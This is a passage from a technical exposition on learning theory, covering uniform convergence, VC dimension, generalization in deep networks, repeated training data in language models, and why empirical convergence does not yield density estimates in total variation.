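For a model fixed in advance, the losses $\ell_\theta(x_1),\dots,\ell_\theta(x_n)$ are independent draws with mean $R(\theta)$, and the law of large numbers gives $R_n(\theta)\to R(\theta)$. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality adds a rate:

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(|R_n(\theta)-R(\theta)|>\varepsilon\bigr)\le2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

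This applies to a test set. On 10,000 images that played no part in training, the measured error rate is within 0.014 of the true error rate with 95 percent confidence, however large the network is.

The argument fails for a model chosen using the same samples. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so every classifier has population risk 1/2, and we compare 1,000 unrelated classifiers on 100 samples. Most get about 50 wrong, give or take 5, but the best of the thousand typically gets only about 34 wrong, and its empirical risk is this low only because we selected it for its performance on these samples.

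An extreme case is a classifier that stores the training list and returns the stored label for any input on the list and 0 for any other input. Its empirical risk is zero for every $n$ if no input occurs with two labels. If the inputs have a density, a new input never matches a stored one, so the population risk is the probability of the label 1.

A guarantee that survives the search has to hold for all candidates at once. Let $\Delta_n$ be the largest deviation,

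$$\Delta_n=\sup_\theta|R_n(\theta)-R(\theta)|,$$

and let $\theta^*$ be the candidate with the smallest population risk. Then

$$R(\hat\theta)\le R_n(\hat\theta)+\Delta_n\le R_n(\theta^*)+\Delta_n\le R(\theta^*)+2\Delta_n.$$

The outer steps use the definition of $\Delta_n$, once for $\hat\theta$ and once for $\theta^*$. The middle step holds because $\hat\theta$ has the smallest empirical risk. So the true risk of $\hat\theta$ exceeds that of the best candidate, $\theta^*$, by at most $2\Delta_n$. If the optimizer stops at an empirical risk 0.01 above the minimum, the bound grows by 0.01.

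The guarantee is relative to the best candidate, so if that candidate is poor, the minimizer is too. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that judging how good the best candidate is remains informal and depends on what one knows about the domain.

### Glivenko-Cantelli classes

A set of functions is a Glivenko-Cantelli class for $P$ if the largest difference between their sample averages and their true averages tends to zero with probability 1. Jian Zhang's *Lecture 7*, from a course on statistical learning, introduces this definition to bound $\Delta_n$.

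The 1933 theorem covers one such class. For each number $t$, let $f_t(x)$ be 1 if $x\le t$ and 0 otherwise. The average of $f_t$ is $F(t)$ under $P$ and $F_n(t)$ over the samples, and the largest difference between these averages over all $t$ is the vertical gap $D_n$. By the theorem, then, the indicator functions of half-lines form a Glivenko-Cantelli class for every $P$ on the line.

The Glivenko-Cantelli theorem is enough to justify training on the samples for some problems. One example is choosing a cutoff for a blood test, where results above the cutoff count as positive. The errors are the sick people at or below the cutoff and the healthy people above it. The theorem applies to the fraction of each group that is misclassified, because each group's errors all lie on one side of the cutoff. With enough samples, the cutoff with the lowest error rate on the samples therefore has nearly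 the lowest error rate in the population.

For a neural network, the class to check is the set of loss functions $\ell_\theta$, one for each setting of the parameters. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (Thompson, 2025) distinguishes this class from the class of models, because the same models can behave well under one loss and badly under another.

Not every natural class qualifies. Caramanis (2000), in *Uniform Glivenko–Cantelli Classes*, gives the example of all continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with values between $-1$ and 1, when $P$ is uniform. For any list of samples, some function in this class equals 1 at every sample and $-1$ everywhere except very close to the samples. Its sample average is 1 and its true average can be made as close to $-1$ as we like, so the largest error is 2 for every $n$. This does not contradict Varadarajan's theorem, which applies to each function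 separately.

Limiting the slope of the functions removes these spikes. On a bounded region, the functions that define the Wasserstein distance, which change by at most one unit per unit of distance, do form a Glivenko-Cantelli class. (The discriminators of adversarial generators are a restricted class as well.)

### How many candidates the samples can tell apart

With $M$ candidates, the probability that at least one of them deviates by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the $M$ separate probabilities:

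$$\mathbb{P}(\Delta_n>\varepsilon)\le 2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples are enough for confidence $1-\delta$. The table takes $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 95 percent confidence, which puts the minimizer within 0.02 of the best candidate.

| Candidates | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18,400 |
| 1,000 | 53,000 |
| 1 million | 87,500 |
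| every setting of 1.65 million parameters with 32 bits each | 183 billion |

The required number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate models, so going from a thousand models to a million requires only 34,500 more samples. But each parameter added to a network multiplies the number of candidates, so the logarithm is proportional to the number of parameters. The last row describes an image network that is small by current standards.

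The bound also requires the loss to be limited. A loss that ranges over an interval of length $B$ requires $B^2$ times as many samples as one that ranges over an interval of length 1. The loss $-\log p_\theta(x)$ has no upper limit, since a model may give a data point a probability close to zero. One remedy for text is to mix the model's prediction with a small share of the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. With 50,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) and a 1 percent share, every token has a probability of at least 1 in 5 million, so the loss for a single prediction is at most about 15.4. The bound then requires about 240 times as many samples.

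There are infinitely many half-lines, so counting candidates doesn't work for them. Instead, we count the different subsets of the samples that they select. On $n$ distinct points of the line, half-lines select only $n+1$ of the $2^n$ subsets (none, the lowest point, the lowest two, and so on).

A class of sets shatters a group of points if it can pick out every subset of them. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest group that the class shatters. For half-lines it is 1, because any half-line that contains the higher of two points also contains the lower. For classifiers that split the plane with a straight line it is 3. Such classifiers can produce all 8 labellings of the corners of a triangle, but only 14 of the 16 labellings of the corners of a square, because no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

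Above the VC dimension, the number of patterns grows only like a power of $n$. Lines produce at most 9,902 labellings of 100 points, out of about $10^{30}$. Jian Zhang's notes show how such a count bounds the error. They first compare the samples with a second, imaginary list of the same size, which replaces the unknown $P$ by finitely many points. Random signs then stand in for the difference between the two lists, and the union bound with Hoeffding's inequality covers the patterns that remain. For half-lines the result is

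$$\mathbb{P}(D_n>\varepsilon)\le8(n+1)e^{-n\varepsilon^2/32}.$$

With the general method, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence then takes about 6.7 million samples, compared with 18,400 using the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. The general method uses about 360 times as many samples here, but it works for every class with a finite VC dimension $d$. A sharper general bound needs a number of samples proportional to $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$.

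If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size keeps the deviation small for all distributions. For any $n$, the class shatters some group of $2n$ points. Let $P$ be uniform on that group. The $n$ samples cover at most half of it, and some set in the class contains the samples and none of the other points. Its probability is 1 under $P_n$ and at most 1/2 under $P$. For classification into two classes, the deviation shrinks at a rate that holds for every $P$ exactly when the VC dimension is finite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved this equivalence in 1971, and Sterkenburg and colleagues call it the fundamental result of the classical theory.

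Requiring one rate for all $P$ is essential. Caramanis shows that the class of all subsets of a countable set is a Glivenko-Cantelli class for each distribution on that set, even though its VC dimension is infinite. The error tends to zero for every $P$, but we can't tell how large $n$ must be without knowing something about $P$.

### What one gradient step estimates

Computing the gradient of $R_n$ exactly takes a pass through all $n$ samples. Stochastic gradient descent draws one sample $x_I$ from $P_n$ instead, and moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient of the loss at that sample. For a fixed list, this gradient is unbiased for the same reason as the average loss of a random batch:

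$$\mathbb{E}_I\bigl[\nabla\ell_\theta(x_I)\bigr]=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1n\nabla\ell_\theta(x_i)=\nabla R_n(\theta).$$

The equal weights $1/n$ are what makes the average come out as the gradient of the empirical risk.

Most programs shuffle the list and go through it in order, and one such pass is called an epoch. During the first epoch, the current parameters $\theta_t$ depend only on samples that the program has already used, so the next sample is independent of $\theta_t$. The gradient at that sample, averaged over its draw from $P$, is therefore $\nabla R(\theta_t)$, the gradient of the population risk. This argument applies only to samples the program has not yet used. A program that draws with replacement will, after $n$ steps, have repeated many samples and missed about 37 percent of the list.

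For convex losses, a single pass over fresh data comes with a guarantee that makes no use of $\Delta_n$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient at step $t$, with length at most $G$, let $\eta$ be the step size, and let the starting point lie at distance $D$ from $\theta^*$. Each step changes the squared distance to $\theta^*$ according to

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|^2=\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2-2\eta\,g_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*)+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

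On average, $\nabla R(\theta_t)$ can replace $g_t$ in the middle term because the sample is fresh, and convexity makes $\nabla R(\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*)$ at least $R(\theta_t)-R(\theta^*)$. Adding up the $n$ steps gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(\theta_t)-R(\theta^*)\bigr]\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta n}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}=\frac{DG}{\sqrt n}\quad\text{for }\eta=\frac{D}{G\sqrt n}.$$

The result does not involve the number of candidates or the VC dimension. It doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because their losses are not convex, but the unbiasedness it relies on still holds for them.

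From the second epoch on, $\theta_t$ depends on the sample that comes next, so the replacement is no longer valid. For example, if the model is a single number $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, its best value is the mean $\mu$ of $P$, but after many passes $\theta$ settles at the sample mean $\bar x$. There the average gradient over the samples is zero, while the gradient of the population risk is $\bar x-\mu$. With 100 samples and a standard deviation of 1, the population gradient is typically about 0.1 in size, and further passes can't reduce it. The experiments in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) compare steps on the empirical loss with steps on the population loss.

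### Duplicates

A data point that occurs $k$ times in the list contributes its loss to $R_n$ with weight $k/n$. If the repeats are independent draws, as with the As and Bs, this weight estimates the point's probability. But repeats can also come from copying, as when many websites mirror one article, and then the weight reflects how often people copied it.

Writing out a list of 1,000 samples ten times gives 10,000 entries but leaves $P_n$ unchanged. The bounds must still use $n=1{,}000$, the number of independent draws.

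Deduplication keeps one copy of each distinct value, which changes the distribution that the model learns. After $n$ draws, a value with probability $p$ appears in the deduplicated list with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If one value has probability 1 percent and another has probability 0.01 percent, the first occurs on average 100 times as often in 1,000 draws. After deduplication, the first is almost certainly present once and the second is present with probability 9.5 percent, so the ratio of their expected weights is about 10. With a million draws, both are almost certainly present and the ratio is about 1. More data makes the deduplicated list a worse estimate of $P$ here, because it moves the weights closer to uniform.

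Deduplication nevertheless improves language models, according to Lee et al. (2022), cited in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026). This is no contradiction if the copying is a selection effect, because the raw list then estimates the distribution of web pages as people have copied them. Removing copies may bring the list closer to the text the model should learn.

### Networks that can fit any labels

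Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether limits on the class of models could explain why image networks work on new images. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images, first with the true labels and then with random ones, keeping the same settings. The table gives their results without regularization, in percent.

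| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

With true labels, all three networks also reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.2 percent training accuracy on random labels. Training on random labels took longer than training on true labels by only a small constant factor. Networks also fitted images of pure noise.

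A bound on $\Delta_n$ that depends only on the architecture and the number of samples must also hold for random labels, where the gap between training and test error is about 90 percentage points. The bound must therefore be at least about 0.9 for the true labels too, although Inception's gap there is only 14 points. With Inception's 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 images, the finite-class bound is 19, even though the deviation can never exceed 1. Test error distinguishes the true labels from the random ones because the test samples had no influence on the choice of the model.

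Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ parameters can produce any labelling of $n$ inputs with $d$ coordinates. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 parameters, a sixteenth as many as Inception has. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the experiment as showing that deep networks cannot generalize. The experiment rules out explanations of generalization based on architecture alone, but allows ones that use the data, the size of the weights or the training algorithm.

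Discarding the networks that training never reaches does not always make the uniform bound useful. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs a problem and proves that the bound is still close to 1 when it covers only the models that the algorithm outputs on typical training sets, even though all of these models have tiny population risk.

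In their construction, each input has a few signal coordinates and $D$ noise coordinates. The signal coordinates equal $2y\mathbf u$, where $\mathbf u$ is a vector of length $1/\sqrt n$, so they reveal the label $y=\pm1$. Each noise coordinate is drawn from a Gaussian with variance $32/D$. One pass of gradient steps over the $n$ samples, starting from zero, produces a linear classifier with signal weights $2n\mathbf u$ and noise weights $\sum_i y_i\mathbf z_i$, where $\mathbf z_i$ is the noise part of sample $i$. The classifier predicts the label 1 when its output is positive.

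On a new input, the signal contributes $4y$ to the output, and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$, which is about 1 when $D=1000n$. The classifier is then wrong on about 4 new inputs in 100,000. On a training input, the noise weights contain a copy of that input's noise, which adds about $32y$ to the output.

If we reverse the noise in every training input and keep the signals and labels, the noise contributes $-32y$ instead of $32y$, the total is about $-28y$, and the classifier gets all of these inputs wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed list is as likely as the original. Whichever quarter of all possible lists we set aside, at least half of the lists remain together with their reversed versions. So training can produce a classifier with a population risk near 0 and an empirical risk of 1 on one of the remaining lists, and the largest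 deviation between the two risks is close to 1.

Uniform convergence requires a small error for every pair of a reachable model and a typical list, including pairs that never occur in a real training run, such as that classifier and that list.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. They placed two classes on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on roughly 4,000 to 65,000 points. Test error fell about as $n^{-0.5}$. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points.

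They also evaluated published bounds for networks trained on handwritten digits with one sample per step. Test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, while the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, because the weights moved further from their starting values with more data. At these rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the error to less than a third and makes the bound more than six times larger. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

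### Guarantees without uniform convergence over the whole class

A small $\Delta_n$ is sufficient for training on the samples to work, but a particular algorithm can succeed on a particular distribution without it. The equivalence with VC dimension concerns learning under every possible $P$. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) uses this distinction to explain how uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability without accounting for one algorithm's success on one distribution. The proof for a single pass over fresh data, for example, does not use uniform convergence.

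The training algorithm also selects among the models that fit. For a linear model that starts at zero, every gradient step adds a multiple of some training input to the weights, so the weights remain a combination of the training inputs. Among all weights that fit the data exactly, the only such combination is the one with the smallest norm. Zhang and colleagues give this as an example of implicit regularization, but say that it does not explain why some architectures generalize better than others. Explicit regularization accounts for only part of how well a network generalizes. Removing both weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) and random cropping of the images lowered Inception's test accuracy from 89.05 to 85.75 percent.

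*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) answers Nagarajan and Kolter by applying uniform convergence to a substitute for the trained model. Consider linear regression with more features than samples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the observed values. The fitted model matches those values exactly, so its empirical risk is 0, but no model can have a population risk below $\sigma^2$, so the deviation is always at least $\sigma^2$. The substitute is the model that the same procedure would have fitted to noise-free values. Under conditions on the features, it belongs to a class whose largest deviation tends to zero. The paper then bounds the difference in risk between the two models directly.

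In a simplified version of Nagarajan and Kolter's example, discarding a few bits of information about the training set gives a suitable substitute. This only partly defends uniform convergence, because uniform convergence explains the substitute's performance and other arguments have to explain the rest.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that old theorems suffice if they treat candidates unequally. Give each candidate a weight $\pi(\theta)$ before seeing the data, with weights that sum to at most 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

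$$R(\theta)\le R_n(\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi(\theta))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With equal weights $1/M$, the result reduces to a one-sided version of the finite-class bound. If models with shorter descriptions get larger weights, a huge class does not loosen the bound as long as training finds a compressible model. With 50,000 images, a network that compresses to one kilobyte (8,000 bits) has a population risk at most 0.24 above its empirical risk. At ten kilobytes, the bound on this gap rises to 0.75.

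Wilson cites informative bounds of this type for models with billions of parameters, but they can be hard to obtain. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), a bound of this kind for language models has to be computed with whole documents as the independent samples, and modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. An informative bound then requires compressing the model by a factor of more than 100, which severely degrades it. The guarantee covers that degraded model, not the one people use.

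Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that appeal to the simplicity of individual models. They argue that the classical theorems connect generalization to the simplicity of a class of models, and that no such theorem follows from calling a single model "simple." Wilson's bound does apply to individual models, which answers part of the objection. It does not explain why networks trained on real images or text turn out both accurate and compressible, which depends on the data and the training algorithm.

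### Repeated samples against fresh ones

An experiment can measure the effect of the substitution directly by training one copy of a model on a repeated list of samples and another on fresh draws. Nakkiran and colleagues did this for image classification, generating 6 million artificial images resembling CIFAR-10 so that they could draw as many samples from $P$ as they needed. They trained one copy of each network on 50,000 images for 100 epochs and the other on 5 million images in a single pass, with the same number of steps.

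The two copies' test errors, measured as the average probability that the network gave to wrong labels, were close even where training and test error were far apart. For 500 randomly chosen architectures, they were often within 3 percentage points of each other. The comparison stopped when the first copy's training error reached 1 percent, because after that the network gains little from repeated samples but keeps improving on fresh data. The gap was larger with fewer samples and without data augmentation. The copies' test losses, unlike their test errors, diverged drastically because the network trained on repeated images became far too confident.

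Language models are a harder test because they are trained to predict probabilities. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation, repeating text for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as using fresh text. Chai and Xiong revisit this result. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes four epochs as a widely cited practical limit but notes an exception, the Phi-4 model, whose developers reported gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data.

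How many times text can usefully be repeated depends on how much of it there is. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports training language models on between 0.2 and 2 billion tokens, for 100 epochs each. For each run, it calculates how much fresh text would give the same validation loss in one pass. Larger data sets could be repeated more times before the results became clearly worse than with fresh text.

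Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated tokens in models with 23 to 361 million parameters, trained for 1 to 16 epochs. They define the value of a repeated token as the number of fresh tokens that would have lowered the loss by the same amount. This value was between 0.87 and 1.02 in the second epoch, so the first repetition was almost as good as new data. With eight epochs, the average value of the repeated tokens was about 0.65 when the model trained on a total of 300 tokens per parameter, but it fell to zero or below when the total was 5 tokens per parameter.

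With the training text fixed at one billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. Training for more epochs than that raised the loss on new text. When the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 on general web text.

The order of the repetitions mattered too. When Chai and Xiong showed the model each portion of the text several times in a row before moving on, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the same repetitions over separate epochs. Shuffling the portions within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01. Every sample had the same weight in all these runs, so the empirical measure was identical. $P_n$ determines which risk training minimizes, but the resulting model also depends on the path the optimizer takes.

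How much repeating the samples helps also depends on regularization. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examined training on a fixed 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on computation. With standard settings, too many epochs eventually raised the loss on new text. This contradicted the formula fitted by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which more epochs never hurt. Increasing the model's size also stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

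Raising the weight decay to about 30 times its usual value for the largest models removed the second problem, and loss then fell steadily with size, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the estimated limit to 3.27 for models of 300 million parameters. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best combination, in which both the size and the number of models go to infinity. Stopping early also keeps a model from fitting the training samples too closely, and diffusion models rely on it.

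The two studies give quite different best epoch counts for similar amounts of text per parameter. The formula Chai and Xiong fitted to their runs gives about 4 epochs for 300 million parameters and 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues found that 16 was best with strong weight decay. The comparison is rough because the texts and optimizers differ. But Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay and expect their thresholds to shift with it, so the four-epoch limit may be due as much to the usual training settings as to the text.

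## Why no density follows from this convergence

Training can run on the samples because it needs only average losses. The convergence in the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem is too weak to justify statements about densities.

Suppose that $P$ has a density, and let $S$ be the set of the $n$ sampled points. Every sample lies in $S$, so $P_n(S)=1$. But $S$ is a finite set of points and has zero length, so $P(S)=0$. Therefore

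$$\mathrm{TV}(P_n,P)=1\quad\text{for every } n.$$

$P_n$ puts all its mass on the sample points, which have probability zero under $P$, so the KL divergence is infinite in both directions. With 18,400 samples, $D_n$ is at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, but the total variation distance is still 1, as it was after the first sample.

If $P$ also has atoms, the total variation distance tends to the probability outside them. For example, if daily rainfall is zero on 70 percent of days and has a density on the rest, the distance tends to 0.3.

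Devroye and Györfi (2002), in *Distribution and Density Estimation*, give a decision problem in which the lack of a density matters. We want to know which of two populations, both with densities, a measurement came from. The usual method compares the two densities at the measured value. If we use the two empirical measures instead, the new value matches no stored sample, so both assign it probability zero and the comparison can't tell us which population it came from.

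The same problem arises when estimating the total variation distance between two unknown distributions from samples. If two lists of samples come from the same density, the true distance is 0, but the lists have no point in common, so the distance between their empirical measures is 1 however long they are. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) contrasts this with the largest gap between distribution functions and, on a bounded region, the Wasserstein distance, whose estimates both converge to the true values as the number of samples grows. Total variation compares the averages of all functions with values between $-1$ and 1, and that set is too large to be a Glivenko-Cantelli class when $P$ has a density.

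### Densities that alternate between 2 and 0

The problem remains even when both distributions have densities, and so have no atoms like those of $P_n$. For example, we can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $2^k$ equal parts and compare the uniform density, which is 1 everywhere, with a density $h_k$ that alternates between 2 and 0 from one part to the next, starting with 2.

The distribution function $H_k$ of $h_k$ climbs at slope 2 across one part and stays flat across the next. It gets ahead of the uniform distribution function by $2^{-k}$ and then falls back level with it, so

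$$\sup_t|H_k(t)-t|=2^{-k},\qquad \mathrm{TV}(h_k,\text{uniform})=\frac12\int_0^1|h_k(x)-1|\,dx=\frac12.$$

The second formula uses Scheffé's identity, by which the total variation distance between two distributions is half the area between their densities. The distributions' probabilities differ most on the set where $h_k$ is 2, which has probability 1 under $h_k$ and 1/2 under the uniform distribution.

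| $k$ | Largest gap between distribution functions | Wasserstein distance | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00049 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.00000048 | 0.5 |

The KL divergence of $h_k$ from the uniform distribution does not shrink either. It is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for every $k$, and the divergence of the uniform distribution from $h_k$ is infinite.

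The binary digits of a uniform number between 0 and 1 behave like independent flips of a fair coin. The density $h_k$ is 2 exactly where the $k$-th binary digit is 0, so a draw from $h_k$ is a uniform number with that one digit set to 0. For $k=10$, this moves half of the numbers, each by about 0.001. Devroye and Györfi show that the total variation distance between two densities is always the smallest fraction of a sample from one density that must be changed to turn it into a sample from the other. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the changed points move.

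If $k=10$ is fixed in advance, a few samples are enough to tell the two distributions apart, because twenty uniform numbers all have 0 as their tenth digit only about once in a million tries. But if $k$ is unknown, no finite list of uniform numbers rules out every $h_k$. Any given digit is 0 in all twenty numbers with probability $2^{-20}$, and there are infinitely many digits, so some digit is certain to be 0 in all of them. The first such digit is typically about a million places in.

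Samples can therefore show that two distributions are far apart in total variation, but showing that they are close requires further assumptions. The gap between two distribution functions is never larger than the total variation distance, so a large gap proves a large distance, but the distance can still be 0.5 when the gap is tiny. Sriperumbudur and colleagues derive other lower bounds on total variation from quantities that can be estimated from samples, such as the Wasserstein distance.

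### Slopes

A density is the slope of its distribution function. Unlike most quantiles, a slope can change a lot when $F$ barely changes. The uniform distribution function and that of $h_{10}$ differ by at most 0.001 at every point, but their slopes differ by 1 almost everywhere. Differentiation is therefore not continuous when we measure distance by the largest vertical gap.

In *Why L1 View and What Is Next?*, Györfi and Krzyżak (2011) translate a commentary by the mathematician N. N. Čencov. He treats estimating a distribution as an inverse problem and compares it to numerical differentiation. Both are ill-posed, meaning small errors in the input can produce large errors in the answer. Čencov does not consider the difficulty very severe, because the distribution function of the samples still converges uniformly to $F$.

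The obvious estimate of the density near $t$ is the slope of $F_n$ over a short step $s$:

$$\frac{F_n(t+s)-F_n(t)}{s}.$$

The numerator is off by at most $2D_n$, so the error in the slope is at most $2D_n/s$. When $D_n=0.01$, this bound is 0.2 for a step of 0.1 and 20 for a step of 0.001. If $n$ is fixed and $s$ shrinks to zero, the estimate becomes 0 at every point that is not a sample. A longer step lowers the bound, but the slope estimates the average density over the step, which for $h_{10}$ and a step of 0.1 is close to 1 everywhere.

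### Other estimators

The empirical measure is only one way to turn a list of samples into a distribution. We could smooth it, fit a neural network, or choose among methods after looking at the data. In 1990 Devroye and Györfi proved that no method works for every distribution. Given any rule that turns $n$ i.i.d. samples into an estimate $Q_n$, there is a distribution $P$ for which, with probability 1,

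$$\mathrm{TV}(Q_n,P)>\frac14\quad\text{for every } n.$$

This $P$ depends on the rule but not on $n$, so no amount of data brings the error below 1/4. The Glivenko-Cantelli theorem applies to this $P$ too, and $D_n$ tends to zero at the usual rate.

The proof in Devroye and Györfi also uses digits. Let $b$ be an infinite string of 0s and 1s. A number drawn from the distribution $P_b$ is written in base three. Its $k$th digit is 0 if $b(k)=0$, and a separate coin flip sets it to 0 or 1 if $b(k)=1$. Base three ensures that different digit strings of 0s and 1s give different numbers.

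Let $A_k$ be the set of such numbers whose $k$-th digit is 0. Its probability under $P_b$ is 1 if $b(k)=0$ and 1/2 if $b(k)=1$. An estimate $Q_n$ with total variation error below 1/4 must assign $A_k$ a probability above 3/4 in the first case and below 3/4 in the second. This holds for every $k$, so a single such estimate would determine the whole infinite string $b$.

But $n$ samples cannot reveal the whole string. If some sample has a 1 at position $k$, then $b(k)$ is certainly 1. If all $n$ samples have a 0 there, either $b(k)=0$ or all $n$ coin flips came up 0. Suppose that we choose $b$ itself by flipping a fair coin for each position. The best guess at an all-zero position is $b(k)=0$, and at any given position this method is wrong with probability $2^{-(n+1)}$. The positions are independent, so the probability that even the best method gets the first $N$ of them right is

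$$\bigl(1-2^{-(n+1)}\bigr)^N,$$

which tends to zero as $N$ grows. With ten samples the error at each position has probability 1 in 2,048, and the probability of getting the first 10,000 positions right is below 1 percent. More samples push the first mistake further out, but the string never ends, so for every $n$ there is a mistake somewhere with probability 1, and $Q_n$ is off by at least 1/4 on the corresponding set. Since this is true for a randomly chosen $b$, it must be true for some particular $b$.

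Györfi and Krzyżak state a stronger form of the theorem, in which any number below 1/2 can replace 1/4. They also give a theorem of Čencov's that every estimation rule has some distribution on which its average total variation error is at least 1/2 in the limit. Using KL divergence instead doesn't avoid the problem. By Pinsker's inequality, KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance, so it stays above 1/8 wherever the total variation error stays above 1/4.

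So consistent estimation in total variation requires restricting the set of possible distributions. *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning* (2023) proves that no counterpart of the VC dimension identifies which restrictions are enough for learning in total variation.

One sufficient restriction is that $P$ has a density, because histograms and kernel estimates then converge to it in total variation. The distributions in the counterexample have no density. For a typical $b$, $P_b$ is singular, which means that it has no atoms but puts all its probability on a set of length zero. According to Györfi and Krzyżak, no rule can reliably decide from samples, even in the limit, whether a distribution without atoms has a density or is singular. Assuming a density is a substantial restriction for images, because data lying exactly on a five-dimensional surface in the 12,288-dimensional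 space of pixel values would be singular.

### Sequences whose frequencies converge

The theorem of 1990 keeps the samples independent and gives up the density. Nobel, Morvai and Kulkarni (1998), in *Density estimation from an individual numerical sequence*, do the reverse. They consider a fixed sequence of numbers $x_1,x_2,\dots$, with no assumption about where it came from, and call $f$ its limiting density if, for every interval $A$,

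$$\frac{\text{number of } i\le n \text{ with } x_i\in A}{n}\;\longrightarrow\;\int_A f(x)\,dx.$$

The largest error over all intervals then also tends to zero, so these sequences satisfy the conclusion of the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem, and we know nothing else about them.

Suppose a procedure estimates the density from the first $n$ numbers in a sequence and returns a function $f_n$. Nobel and colleagues prove that every such procedure fails on some sequence with a limiting density $f$, in the sense that the area between $f_n$ and $f$ does not tend to zero. The infinite sequence determines $f$ because it determines every interval's probability. But each estimate uses only finitely many numbers, and the frequencies may take arbitrarily long to approach those probabilities.

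Given any procedure, we can assume that it converges to the limiting density whenever that density is one of the alternating densities $h_k$, since otherwise it has already failed. We start the sequence with numbers that look like independent draws from $h_1$, and continue until the area between the procedure's estimate and $h_1$ is at most 1/4. Then we switch to numbers that look like draws from $h_2$. A finite beginning doesn't affect limiting frequencies, so if we continued this way forever, the limiting density would be $h_2$ and the estimate would have to converge to it. We wait until the estimate is within 1/4 of $h_2$, switch to $h_3$, and so on.

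At the ends of the stages, the estimates are close to $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ and so on. The area between any two of these densities is 1, so the area between the estimates at the ends of any two different stages is at least 1/2. The estimates therefore do not converge.

The frequencies do converge. Under $h_k$, the probability of any interval is within $2^{1-k}$ of its length, so later stages fill the intervals more evenly. However, the first few numbers of a new stage may be badly spread. Nobel and colleagues therefore end stage $k$ only when the list is at least $k$ times as long as the initial part of stage $k+1$ that may be uneven. That part then makes up at most $1/(k+1)$ of the list. The fraction of numbers in every interval stays within $4/k$ of the interval's length throughout stage $k+1$, so the limiting density is uniform.

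At the end of stage 100, every interval's frequency is within about 0.04 of its length, but the area between the procedure's estimate and the uniform density is at least 3/4. Glivenko-Cantelli convergence alone therefore does not determine a density estimate, and any proof that such an estimate converges must use some further fact about the samples or about $P$.

We could estimate the density if we knew a bound on its variation before seeing the data. The variation of a function is the total of all its rises and falls, which for $h_{10}$ is 2,046. Any such bound leaves only finitely many of the $h_k$ possible, and Nobel and colleagues give a histogram method that converges for every sequence whose density satisfies the bound. Knowing only that the variation is finite is not enough, since it is finite for every $h_k$.

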